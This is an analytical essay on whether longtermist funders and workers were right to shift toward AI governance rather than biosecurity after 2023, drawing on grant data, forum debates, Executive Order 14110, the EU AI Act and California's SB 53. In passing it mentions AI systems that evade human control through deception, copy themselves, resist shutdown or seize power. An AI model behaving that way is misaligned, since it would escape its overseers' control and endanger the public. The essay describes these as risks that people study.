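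According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*, most of Horizon's fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology. Longtermist money was therefore placing people who could advise on biological threats in the same city as AI advisers, at about the same time, yet there was no comparable rush to act on pandemics. This is weak evidence, because the two groups may have differed in size and seniority, but it suggests that fellowships alone could not produce the attention AI received.

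Some longtermists complained that their funders did too little to rouse the public. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA* cited the campaigner Holly Elmore, who wrote that many effective altruist institutions did not want to fund public advocacy for a pause because it could jeopardise their influence. If she was right, these institutions preferred access to officials over publicity. Her account fits the complaint about fellows in Senate offices better than the charge that longtermists paid for a public panic.

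David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made the broader charge in 2025 that Open Philanthropy's money had bought a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI (Fortune, 2025). He cited polling in which 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 percent in the United States, and attributed the gap to "propaganda money". The two countries differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of a foundation's spending. Sacks would at least need to show that American opinion changed after that spending, and changed more among people it reached. The article included a reply defending "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing AI's risks and realising its benefits.

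Neither Sacks, who wanted less regulation of AI, nor critics such as Venkatasubramanian were arguing for pandemic preparedness. A longtermist who accepts that funded advocates exaggerated the political demand for AI safety still has to show that biosecurity was the better use of the money.

### Status, pay and interesting work

Tyler John, a longtermist who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as tylermjohn, argued in a short post written no later than June 2025 that too many people working on global catastrophic risks had moved into AI and too few were working on biological threats. He suspected that his colleagues had chosen AI partly for the wrong reasons, namely that experience at the new frontier of technology helped their careers and that the work carried more prestige.

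John was not saying that AI mattered less than people thought, and one of his main reasons for worrying about biology was that AI models might soon help people with little training carry out an attack, if they could not already. He expected safeguards on the models to fail because users could bypass them and developers of open models would soon match the leading ones. He also thought controls on biological supplies were not working. That left defences that would protect people no matter who released a pathogen, such as good masks for essential workers and ultraviolet light that makes indoor air safer. John said that biosecurity specialists had a clear plan and available funding but lacked enterprising people who could take on a large project without close supervision. He thought the next three to five such people who were undecided between the two causes should choose biosecurity.

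A researcher who joins an AI institute for the salary may still prevent a disaster, so motives alone do not show where someone is most useful. The stronger version of John's argument is that altruists are easier to replace in AI. Pay and prestige also attract people with no interest in longtermism, so if one applicant turns down a well-regarded AI job, someone nearly as good may take it, whereas a project to stockpile masks may have no second applicant. The incentives that draw altruists to AI therefore reduce what each of them adds there, except in jobs that require an unusual concern about extinction.

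A reader offered two less embarrassing explanations for the imbalance. The first was that there were few good ways to start working on the worst biological threats, because people in the field feared that recruiting openly would spread dangerous ideas. The second was that the case for biology as a threat to humanity's survival was less compelling than the case for AI. John granted both points and agreed that the failure to attract and train people was probably the biggest cause. But he doubted that most people in the movement still focused strictly on extinction, and suspected that money, social influences and how interesting AI is mattered more than the extinction argument. He added, "Or at least they have had a bigger effect on my choices."

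John's testimony is candid, but it comes from one person, and he offered no survey to support it. He has identified a plausible bias but hasn't shown how large it is. To test his claim, someone would have to ask longtermists which cause they would choose if both offered equal pay, prestige and training.

He did not object to following political openings in general. In another post on the same page, he proposed using the second Trump administration's enthusiasm for deregulation, perhaps to ease the requirements for vaccine trials or the use of ultraviolet light. He doubted that there was much useful work of this kind and warned that badly chosen proposals could do harm. But his suggestion shows that a longtermist in biosecurity could also look for moments when officials were willing to act, even if the subject was not in the news.

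### A larger risk with less left to do

Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy and was known mainly for her research on AI. In *Ajeya's Quick takes* (2 October 2025), she advised some "generalist" effective altruists to consider leaving AI safety and policy for biosecurity. By generalists she meant people who were good at operations, analysis, writing or getting projects done. She still thought AI was a much larger danger than biology, putting the existential risk at about 20 to 30 percent from AI and 1 to 3 percent from biology.

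Her reason was that biosecurity was far more neglected and had plenty of straightforward work that could solve much of the problem. New organisations could develop ways to detect pathogens, stockpile protective equipment or improve sterilisation. She thought such work was much harder to find in AI, especially outside technical research. Muehlhauser's old worry about sign uncertainty helps explain the difference. An adviser who helps write an AI law may not know for years whether it made the world safer. Someone who gets better masks to hospital staff can check how many they have and how well the masks work, and has much less reason to fear making the danger worse.

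Cotra thought the move to biosecurity would particularly suit people who were troubled by how hard it was to tell whether their AI work did any good, who had training in science or engineering, or who liked solving technical problems but were not suited to machine learning research. A background in biology was not essential. She was not asking AI governance specialists to leave their field, and an experienced adviser whom senators already trusted might still be more useful in AI.

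When the forecaster Eli Lifland asked about Cotra's estimate for biology, she said she believed it covered people using AI to make and release worse pathogens, but not an AI system using biological weapons to seize power. Since defences against disease would help in that case too, she thought the comparison slightly understated the value of biosecurity. Lifland also objected that whoever shapes advanced AI may influence how good the future is, as well as whether humanity survives. Cotra agreed that this was a strong reason for anyone suited to such work to stay in AI, but said that the great majority of generalists in the field were working on AI takeover and more ordinary misuse, which she considered fairly comparable with biosecurity.

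The philosopher David Thorstad objected to her argument because he saw little evidence that biology posed an existential risk at all. When people did tell him what they feared, he said, it was not very plausible. Cotra's colleague Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led Open Philanthropy's biosecurity work, gave the example of mirror life, which he would consider an existential risk if humanity were unprepared. These would be organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in nature, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. If Thorstad is right, the neglect of biosecurity does not give longtermists a good reason to work on it, because solving a small part of a tiny existential risk is worth little however few people are working on it.

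Cotra warned that biosecurity was not her field and that she was relying partly on others' judgment of how large the risk was. Julian Hazell, in *julianhazell's Quick takes*, repeated her advice with a similar warning, though he was quite confident that generalists looking for a new job should at least strongly consider biosecurity. Cotra was also inviting readers to apply to work with her employer's biosecurity team. But she had spent years on AI and thought it the greater danger, so it is hard to attribute her advice to loyalty to a rival cause.

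### Misreading tractability and staying too long

Leicht accuses advocates of misreading tractability by taking politicians' willingness to discuss AI as evidence that advocates could obtain strong, lasting rules. Barnett also thinks longtermists misjudged what they could add, but for a different reason. He expected the rules to come and doubted that they required public campaigning. The critics in Washington go further and suspect that longtermists helped create the political interest that later seemed to confirm their judgement.

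Cotra does not accuse longtermists of following public attention. Her advice in October 2025 was about which job to take next, and it is compatible with the belief that moving into AI policy in 2023 was right. A field can need many more people and later reach the point where the next generalist would do more good elsewhere. John's main complaint is that too many people went into AI and stayed there, although his doubts about model safeguards and safety tests are also a criticism of some AI policies.

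Only Cotra and John name biosecurity as the alternative. Barnett would first send people to neglected problems within AI, and Leicht would have had them build institutions in that field. A defender of the 2023 decision could therefore accept much of what all four say about how longtermists worked on AI and still deny that the decision itself was a mistake. To show that it was, a critic would have to establish that the same people and money could have achieved more against pandemics at the time.

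## Whether money and people moved because of the opening

Defenders and critics of the turn towards AI both assume that the events of 2023 changed what longtermists did. If most of the money moved before ChatGPT, or after governments had lost interest, the policy window had little effect on the decision they are arguing about. Coefficient Giving's grants are the best way to check, because it is the largest longtermist funder and its leaders have regularly explained their choices.

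### What the largest funder spent

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* set out recent spending on both causes. The funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting the organisations they join). It expected to commit over $1 billion to this work in 2026. Biosecurity received $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 by the time of publication.

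Figures for earlier years come from other people's counts. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruists gave about $40 million to work on AI risk and $41 million to biosecurity in 2019. According to *Historical EA funding data*, a 2022 tally of published grants, 80,000 Hours counted everything in Open Philanthropy's database and added guesses for donors who published no records. A reader of the tally also sorted Open Philanthropy's grants for roughly the first half of 2022 by cause. Some AI grants, including one worth over $13 million, were labelled only as "longtermism" in the database, so the AI figure for that year is a minimum.

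| Year | AI | Biosecurity | What the figures include |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $40 million | $41 million | 80,000 Hours' estimate for all effective altruist donors |
| 2020–2021 | no separate figure | no separate figure | Berger gives only the combined growth of catastrophic-risk grants from 2019 to 2022 |
| 2022 | over $14 million | $14.4 million | Open Philanthropy grants published for about half the year |
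| 2023 | no separate figure | no separate figure | Berger reports little growth in catastrophic-risk grants as a whole |
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | Coefficient Giving's commitments; AI means technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | As for 2024 |
| 2026 | over $1 billion | over $150 million | AI is the amount expected for the full year; biosecurity is the amount committed by September |

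AI and biosecurity funding were level in 2019, and by 2024 AI received 5.6 times as much, but part of that gap arises because the rows don't all count the same kinds of spending. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that technical AI safety research received $46 million in 2024, about one and a half times as much as biosecurity. The other $122 million in AI funding went to security and fieldbuilding, some of which 80,000 Hours probably counted in 2019 as general support for the effective altruism movement.

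Biosecurity funding has kept pace with AI governance funding since 2024. Both budgets slightly more than doubled in 2025, and by September 2026 biosecurity had received over twice its 2025 total. A longtermist who thinks the balance is wrong therefore has to object mainly to the gap that existed by 2024.

There is little sign that Open Philanthropy cut biosecurity funding to pay for AI. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* reports a quick comparison of its grants with those of roughly the previous five years. Funding for AI had risen, while funding for other catastrophic risks had stayed about the same, and the update concludes that the extra AI money came from causes outside longtermism. A reader questioned this because several well-known research groups that study other global catastrophes had shrunk, though those groups also depended on donors the comparison left out. Even with steady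 funding, Open Philanthropy may have missed an opportunity if biosecurity could have used more money.

### Grants for AI governance

The window should have affected policy work more than any other kind, yet Coefficient's September figures do not identify governance grants. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 directory of donors, lists 226 published AI grants from Coefficient for 2025, totaling about $400 million. That total covers two whole funds, including their non-technical work. Governance spending can't be calculated by subtracting the $351 million from it, because the bulletin counts published grants and Coefficient counts all its commitments.

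The published grants have also become a worse guide to spending. Berger (2025) warned in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the database generally omits money from donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15 percent of the funds raised or directed in 2024. One reader of the 2025 update thought the database might be missing as much as half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks.

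The evidence for a move into policy is therefore indirect. Campos and Schiff write in their handbook chapter, *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, that the field shifted much of its focus from technical research to policy after ChatGPT, and that Open Philanthropy quickly increased its policy grants. They give a cumulative total of $330 million for the whole field by 2023 but no yearly amounts for governance. Berger wrote in March 2024 that grants for catastrophic risks as a whole hadn't "increased much yet". Both accounts can be true if grants for governance grew while grants for other catastrophic-risk work shrank.

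Funding for technical research may have shrunk. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (22tom, 2024) found $28 million in technical grants recorded for 2024 as of that October, and a fall in annual spending from a peak in 2022. Late reporting explains some of the fall, since Coefficient later put the full-year total at $46 million. If the rest of the fall was real, the funder moved money from technical work to policy at about the time one would expect if it was responding to the window.

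Technical and policy work overlap, though. Of the $28 million, 68 percent went to ways of testing what AI models can do, and Berger reported that the US and British governments were already using some of the resulting tests. Such a grant could be a response to the policy window even when the funder classifies it as technical research.

### What happened before, during and after the window

Open Philanthropy's grants for catastrophic risks grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, according to Berger, so a large expansion came before ChatGPT. He did not give the amounts or divide them between AI and biosecurity. His 2019 total was probably lower than the combined 2019 estimate for the two causes, because seven times that estimate would be more than $550 million, and Open Philanthropy gave only about $750 million to all its causes in 2023.

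A forecast from July 2022, just before the window, gives another baseline. Grilo (2022), in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, fitted a straight line to the funder's past AI grants, which had been rising by about $9 million a year. He projected $105 million for 2025, which implies about $96 million for 2024. The fit was loose, with the line accounting for only 40 percent of the variation between years.

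Whether 2024 funding was above that line depends on what one counts. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, which is well below the line, while Coefficient's figure of $168 million, which includes fieldbuilding, is well above it. Funding in 2025 was more clearly above the line, since technical research alone received $157 million, about 50% more than Grilo had projected for all AI grants. A straight-line projection may have been too low because the budget was already accelerating, but the clearest break from the old trend came in 2025, two years after the Bletchley summit.

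Berger described Open Philanthropy's expansion in 2023 as "more about staffing than funding". Between 2019 and 2022, the number of programme staff working on catastrophic risks had only doubled while their grants grew sevenfold. A joint hiring round announced in autumn 2023 was expected to bring in 10 to 15 people. Open Philanthropy had also paused new commitments on catastrophic risks and lifted the pause early in 2023, so some of that year's activity made up for the pause.

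Hiring could have delayed the window's effect on grants. Someone hired in early 2024 to ease the staff shortage that Berger regretted might not have recommended many large grants until 2025. If so, the later growth was partly a delayed effect of the 2023 window. But the funder wanted more staff anyway, because its grants had outgrown its team before the window opened.

One grant also fits poorly with the idea that Open Philanthropy simply followed publicity. Berger listed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction among the achievements of 2023. But after supporting the centre in April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave it an "exit grant" of $1.87 million, enough for about one more year. A funder that valued attention above all would have had reason to keep funding the centre.

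Open Philanthropy was then disappointed with policy progress. Berger wrote in March 2025 that governments had shown less interest in AI safety in 2024 than in 2023, while technical research had become more fruitful. With more capable models, researchers could test, for example, whether an AI would try to avoid being shut down, which earlier writers could only predict. He thought Open Philanthropy had been too slow to increase technical grants. It had struggled to hire senior people and had been disappointed with past results. It then invited proposals worth at least $40 million. The governance team carried on, and in 2024 it issued its first open call for proposals, covering six subjects.

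Technical grants more than tripled in 2025, a disappointing year for policy. If the policy window had been the main reason for funding AI, growth should have slowed. Berger explained in a March 2026 letter that researchers now had promising directions to pursue and mainly lacked money and people. This is also an argument about tractability, but the change came from the AI models rather than governments.

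The largest increase came later still. In the same letter, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026 because the funder might spend its limited staff time creating new organisations. But by September the funder expected to commit over $1 billion. It had committed $352 million in August, about as much as in all of 2025, and had approved $160 million for one new research organisation, Resolution.

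Coefficient Giving gave two main reasons for the urgency. Many experts now expected transformative AI sooner than before, perhaps within a few years, and new donors might soon bring in far more money, which existing groups would need time to prepare for. Neither reason was government interest. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger said that building AI safeguards was a natural role for philanthropy because government would not move as fast.

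In 2024 he cited government action as a sign that AI work was more tractable, and in 2026 he cited government slowness as a reason for donors to step in. Both claims could be right, since officials can be receptive to advice and still leave gaps. But a funder who counts both action and delay in favour of AI needs another way to tell when the next dollar would do more good elsewhere.

Other donors also arrived late. In October 2023, *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* described four new grantmakers that were committing only $8.5 million to $9.7 million between them that year, some of it to causes other than AI. This supports Berger's claim that little other philanthropic money was going into the field. By 2026, the bulletin's estimates for donors other than Coefficient added up to nearly $800 million. That sum is rough, because it counts some money twice and includes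 one large entry that is a half-year total doubled. Even so, the argument that the field was neglected, which was sound in early 2024, is much weaker now.

### Where people went

More people worked on AI safety than on biosecurity well before the window. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours had estimated that about 18 percent of committed effective altruists worked on AI safety and 4 percent on biosecurity, although the two causes received almost equal funding in 2019. Someone working in biosecurity compared these shares with Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk and concluded that more people should move into biosecurity, because AI had 4.5 times as many people but Ord thought its risk was only about three times as great.

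That comparison assumes that people should be divided in proportion to risk, which is the best rule only if an extra person reduces each risk by a similar fraction. But the figures do show that the imbalance existed before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT cannot have caused all of it.

More people moved into AI after 2022. Campos and Schiff describe a large influx of interested people who placed heavy demands on the few existing experts. The training programme MATS began as a side project of some students connected with Stanford, with five fellows in its first group and no permanent full-time staff. By 2026 it was running several groups a year of about 100 people each and accepting 4 to 7 percent of applicants. It reported that over 80 percent of its former fellows worked full-time in AI safety and security. Open Philanthropy had first funded it in 2019, so earlier decisions contributed to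 its growth, as did the surge of applicants.

The high number of rejections makes the case for sending still more newcomers into AI less obvious. If a programme turns away at least 93 percent of applicants, one fewer applicant probably makes little difference to it. Even so, Coefficient Giving reported more promising projects than people to work on them in both AI safety and biosecurity. The shortage appears to be of people who can lead a project, and having many applicants for training places does not fix it.

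The most visible change in career advice came in March 2025, when 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus its new work on helping people prepare for AI as capable as humans across most tasks. Its existing advice on other problems would stay online. Its main stated reason was that companies might plausibly build such AI by 2030. The decision matters because the organisation advises many of the graduates choosing between the two causes. But it came over a year after Bletchley and two months after President Trump had revoked Biden's order, when the policy window was closing in the US.

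Open Philanthropy's own staff also grew during 2024, from just over 100 people to nearly 150 across all its causes. According to the bulletin, the number working on AI safety in 2026 is about 70. Some experienced staff, including Ajeya Cotra, left for outside research groups. Berger wrote that he was competing for staff with AI companies where safety researchers could earn millions of dollars a year. No biosecurity employer pays that much for comparable work, which somewhat supports the suspicion that pay draws people towards AI.

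### Whether longtermists responded to COVID-19 in the same way

Longtermists who believe in following political openings should have moved towards biosecurity when COVID-19 created one. In 2020 and 2021 the pandemic dominated politics, and US legislators were considering large preparedness bills. If longtermists ignored that opening but rushed into AI governance when one appeared there, they were probably responding to something besides the prospect of government action.

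Some longtermists did respond. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, began making grants in early 2022. According to a reader of *Historical EA funding data*, it gave $30 million to biosecurity and $20 million to AI in its first months. Bankman-Fried's brother Gabe led Guarding Against Pandemics, which lobbied Congress for more spending on prevention. A political committee financed mainly by Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million to support Carrick Flynn's 2022 campaign for Congress. Flynn, who had previously worked on AI governance, ran on a promise to prevent pandemics and lost his primary.

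Flynn moved toward pandemic policy, and longtermists later made the opposite move, toward AI governance. No list of grants included his campaign money, so counts of philanthropic spending understate how much longtermists tried to use the pandemic window.

Open Philanthropy is the largest funder, but its response to the pandemic is harder to find. It spent less on biosecurity in 2024 than the whole movement is estimated to have spent in 2019, before the pandemic. That comparison is rough, because the 2019 figure includes other donors and a funder may record a multi-year grant all at once. The $14.4 million in published biosecurity grants for early 2022 included $10 million for other organisations to distribute. Even allowing for this, Open Philanthropy's biosecurity budget showed no lasting growth after the pandemic comparable to the later growth in its AI budget.

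One reasonable explanation for the difference is that governments spent heavily on vaccines, tests and treatment during COVID-19, so a private donor might have expected to add little. In 2023 governments were interested in AI but spent far less on making it safe. This only partly justifies the difference, because most emergency spending was aimed at COVID-19 itself, and work on deliberately engineered pathogens remained neglected. A donor could have used public fear of COVID-19 to prepare for a worse pandemic.

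The collapse of FTX in November 2022 confounds the comparison. It removed the donor who had responded most strongly to the pandemic, just weeks before ChatGPT came out. If Bankman-Fried's fund had survived, biosecurity might have grown alongside AI. The test therefore suggests that Open Philanthropy responded more to the AI opening, but it is much weaker evidence about longtermists in general.

### Rival explanations

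The FTX collapse gave Open Philanthropy a strong reason to spend more on catastrophic risks, whatever governments did. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to eventually give tens of billions of dollars, and Berger estimated that losing this money more than halved the funding he expected for the field. On his assumption about returns, this made the next dollar more than twice as effective. But the Future Fund had given more to biosecurity than to AI in its first months, so its collapse does not explain why AI pulled ahead. An existing preference for AI explains the uneven division of people before 2023 and the weak response to COVID-19, though the nearly equal funding in 2019 counts against it. Shorter timelines fit the growth of 2025 and 2026 best. Berger says he was sceptical of the AI work at first and changed his mind as the models kept improving, and both Coefficient and 80,000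 Hours cite timelines as a main reason for doing more. The funders were also getting richer, partly because of the AI boom, which would have raised spending on both causes. The policy window probably affected hiring and the choice between technical and governance grants in 2023 and 2024, but it is a poor explanation for the much larger sums that followed.

Funders' explanations are weak evidence about their motives, because ChatGPT changed several things at once. It alerted politicians, drew in applicants and persuaded some experts that powerful AI would come sooner. The most useful missing record is a monthly list of all Coefficient's commitments since 2019, including unpublished ones, divided between AI governance, technical AI work and biosecurity. If the policy window drove the spending, governance grants should have jumped after the spring of 2023 and levelled off as political interest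 faded. Technical grants should have risen soon after grantmakers revised their forecasts, regardless of what legislators were doing, if the main cause was the belief that powerful AI would come sooner. Scores for proposals that narrowly failed would show whether the funder had become more lenient towards AI or had received better applications.

The best evidence on whether people moved would come from following the same individuals from 2021 onwards and recording which jobs they applied for, were offered and took. The EA Survey asks effective altruists to rate causes, but a different group of volunteers answers each time, so a higher average for AI could mean that people changed their minds or that ChatGPT brought in newcomers who already cared about AI. Job records could also distinguish direct losses to biosecurity, such as a biosecurity specialist who switched to AI, from recruits who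 would never have worked on pandemics, such as some computer scientists.

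## What the AI opening produced and what survived

Of the 2023 window's products, only Executive Order 14110 and the EU's AI Act placed legal duties on the companies that build frontier models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, while the Act is still in force. Everything else from that year was a statement, a promise, a series of meetings or a new office that could test a model only if its developer agreed. As of December 2026, the binding American rules are state laws from 2025 or later, and Congress is still arguing over whether they should stand.

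### Statements, promises and meetings

The signatories of the May 2023 statement declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the forum LessWrong, mentions that the heads of the three leading AI companies and executives from Microsoft and Google signed, and that nobody signed for Meta. The announcement's stated aim was to bring extinction risk further into the Overton window.

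The statement did not call for any rule, agency or budget, so nobody could later repeal it. Any effect it had would have to show up in what politicians felt able to propose afterwards.

In July 2023 the White House obtained more specific promises from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, and to share information about the risks. They also promised to protect model weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to run a copy, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered much the same subjects. Breaking a commitment could embarrass a company but carried no fine. Anderljung and Korinek considered self-regulation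 a useful first step but very unlikely to protect the public sufficiently, and thought the turmoil on OpenAI's board that November had exposed the weaknesses of self-regulation.

Between September and December 2023, Senate Majority Leader Schumer convened nine closed sessions, the AI Insight Forums, at which company heads, researchers, union leaders and civil rights advocates briefed senators. In May 2024 he and three colleagues published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development outside defence but left most of the legislative drafting to committees. Berger later cited the forums as an example of much-discussed interest that led to no meaningful AI legislation in 2024.

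### What Executive Order 14110 required

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), went further by instructing the Secretary of Commerce to require continuing reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a potential "dual-use foundation model". It defined this as a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were making it much easier for non-experts to obtain weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

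Companies had to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training from interference
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them against theft
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote guidance on testing, the reports had to include any tests a company had done of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

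Nobody can be sure what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it, so the order used computing power as an interim test. The duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 mathematical operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. A computing cluster had to be reported if it was housed in one data centre, had sufficiently fast connections and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster just big enough to report would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the 10^26 threshold. Real training runs use the chips less efficiently and would take longer.

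Anderljung and Korinek accepted the threshold as a first step but warned that computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is only a proxy for how dangerous it is. They expected governments to adjust the threshold over time.

### The order's legal basis and its end

Biden had no AI statute to rely on, so the order rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry to support national defence. The act also lets the president demand information to study whether American industry can support national defence. Makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software were already using AI, so Commerce argued in a proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) that the government needed to know which powerful models existed, how reliable they were and whether an enemy could steal or disable them. Commerce also argued that the government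 needed to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons.

A brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, called parts of the order a significant overreach. Earlier presidents had used the act to address shortages of physical goods, and the brief argued that the act's definition of national defence did not cover regulating AI. The objection is stronger against controlling what companies build than against asking them questions, because the act gives the president wide powers to gather information.

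On 26 January 2024, Commerce sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed making the reports quarterly. A company would have to disclose any qualifying training run or cluster planned for the next six months, then answer the department's questions within 30 days. Commerce estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them rich technology firms, and that the work would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. The burden was light for companies of that size, and Commerce believed that all or virtually all models in use were still below the training threshold.

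Even in full force, the order would mainly have kept officials informed. Anderljung and Korinek wrote that it was unclear how the government could intervene if Commerce learned that a dangerous model was about to go on sale without adequate safeguards. The president had some emergency powers, but Congress had designed none of them for this purpose.

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump repealed it on his first day in office. *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), the White House text sent to Congress, lists it among 78 presidential actions that he revoked together. The opening criticises diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI. Trump also told his advisers to review what agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as they saw fit. The earlier work therefore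 did not all disappear that day, but the order that the proposed reporting rule was meant to carry out was no longer in force.

Because Biden had imposed the reporting duty without a vote in Congress, Trump could remove it without one, as the RAND researchers had warned. A statute would have been more durable, but there was little sign in 2023 or 2024 that Congress would pass one.

### The summits and the institutes

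The Bletchley Declaration committed its signatories to cooperate on understanding AI's risks and developing policies to address them, but governments could not enforce these commitments against each other. The summit also launched an international scientific review of AI safety, chaired by Bengio, which published its first full report in January 2025. Unlike the declaration, the review gave governments a regular account of the evidence, though it left them to decide how to respond.

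At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks setting out what level of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would keep their models below it. These promises were more specific than the July 2023 commitments but equally voluntary. Berger wrote that the French government renamed its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and sidelined discussion of safety. The US and Britain, the host at Bletchley, declined to sign its closing declaration. India hosted the following meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The summits therefore continued after the political interest that started them had faded, though with a different purpose.

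The AI Safety Institutes lasted better. The British government built its institute from a taskforce set up earlier in 2023, while the American institute was part of NIST. Neither began with a legal power to demand a model. Leicht noted at the end of 2024 that Britain's new Labour government seemed to be keeping most of its Conservative predecessor's commitments on AI safety, making Britain an exception.

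Both institutes then dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the government said it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These changes were a sign that "AI safety" had become politically awkward, but they were not entirely a loss for longtermists, because a British institute that stopped studying bias had more staff time for weapons and cyberattacks, which mattered more to people worried about catastrophe.

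The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI had also agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators. The briefing adds that the agreements did not make the tests public or cover every frontier company. Under such agreements, an institute can find dangerous abilities only in models that developers are willing to share, so it will miss the developers most likely to be careless.

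### The European rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act before ChatGPT's release, without separate rules for general-purpose models. The provisional agreement of December 2023 added a category for models that pose "systemic risk". A model falls into this category by default if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. That is a tenth of the American threshold and, according to Anderljung and Korinek, roughly what the most powerful models of the time had needed.

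Every developer of a general-purpose model sold in the EU must keep technical documentation, give necessary information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model or fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

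This is the strongest surviving rule that governments wrote during the window. It applies to American companies that want to sell in Europe, and no single politician can revoke it. Leicht doubted how far its influence would reach as Europe became less important in AI, and described the act as very unpopular in the member states that mattered most to the industry. The act has been enforced for only four months, which is too short to judge whether the Commission will use its powers against a large company, or whether a developer would change a model because of them.

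The EU was legislating on AI anyway, so longtermists can claim credit at most for the systemic-risk rules, which France and some other governments resisted late in the negotiations. If advocacy helped secure those rules, that is a smaller achievement than the whole law but more relevant to extinction risk.

### Why the mood changed in 2024

A year after citing the "raft of legislation" as evidence of tractability, Berger admitted that 2024 had brought "less policy appetite for AI safety and security than 2023". His main example was California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to assess the risk of catastrophic harm before release and to be able to shut the models down. It would also have protected employees who reported dangers. The state legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill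 singled out the largest and costliest models even if they weren't used for risky purposes, while smaller models might be just as dangerous.

Berger also wrote that an explicit, well-organised lobby against AI safety regulation had emerged. He thought this was partly easy to explain, because companies had more money at stake and safety had become a prominent public issue before AI had done any large and visible harm. But he "didn't predict this degree of countermobilization", and he wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped in ways they could have avoided. He believed that the first version of the California bill had roused at least some thoughtful and influential opponents, and that the hostility of people who favour openly released models had been damaging.

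Berger had funded many of the advocates, so he had little reason to exaggerate their difficulties. His account also undermines how he had judged tractability the year before, because some of the policy measures he had counted as progress were provoking the opposition that made further work harder. A funder who judges a policy window by the amount of activity will tend to be most optimistic just before opponents have organised.

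### What the states enacted

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked experts to advise on frontier AI, and their final report in June 2025 favoured requiring companies to disclose more about their safety practices. In September he signed SB 53, a California law by Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who disclose serious dangers. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law took effect in January 2026.

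SB 53 requires less than the bill Newsom vetoed. It doesn't oblige a developer to build a shutdown mechanism or give the state authority to stop a release. It mainly turns promises like those made in Seoul into legal obligations, so a company that quietly abandons its published framework breaks the law.

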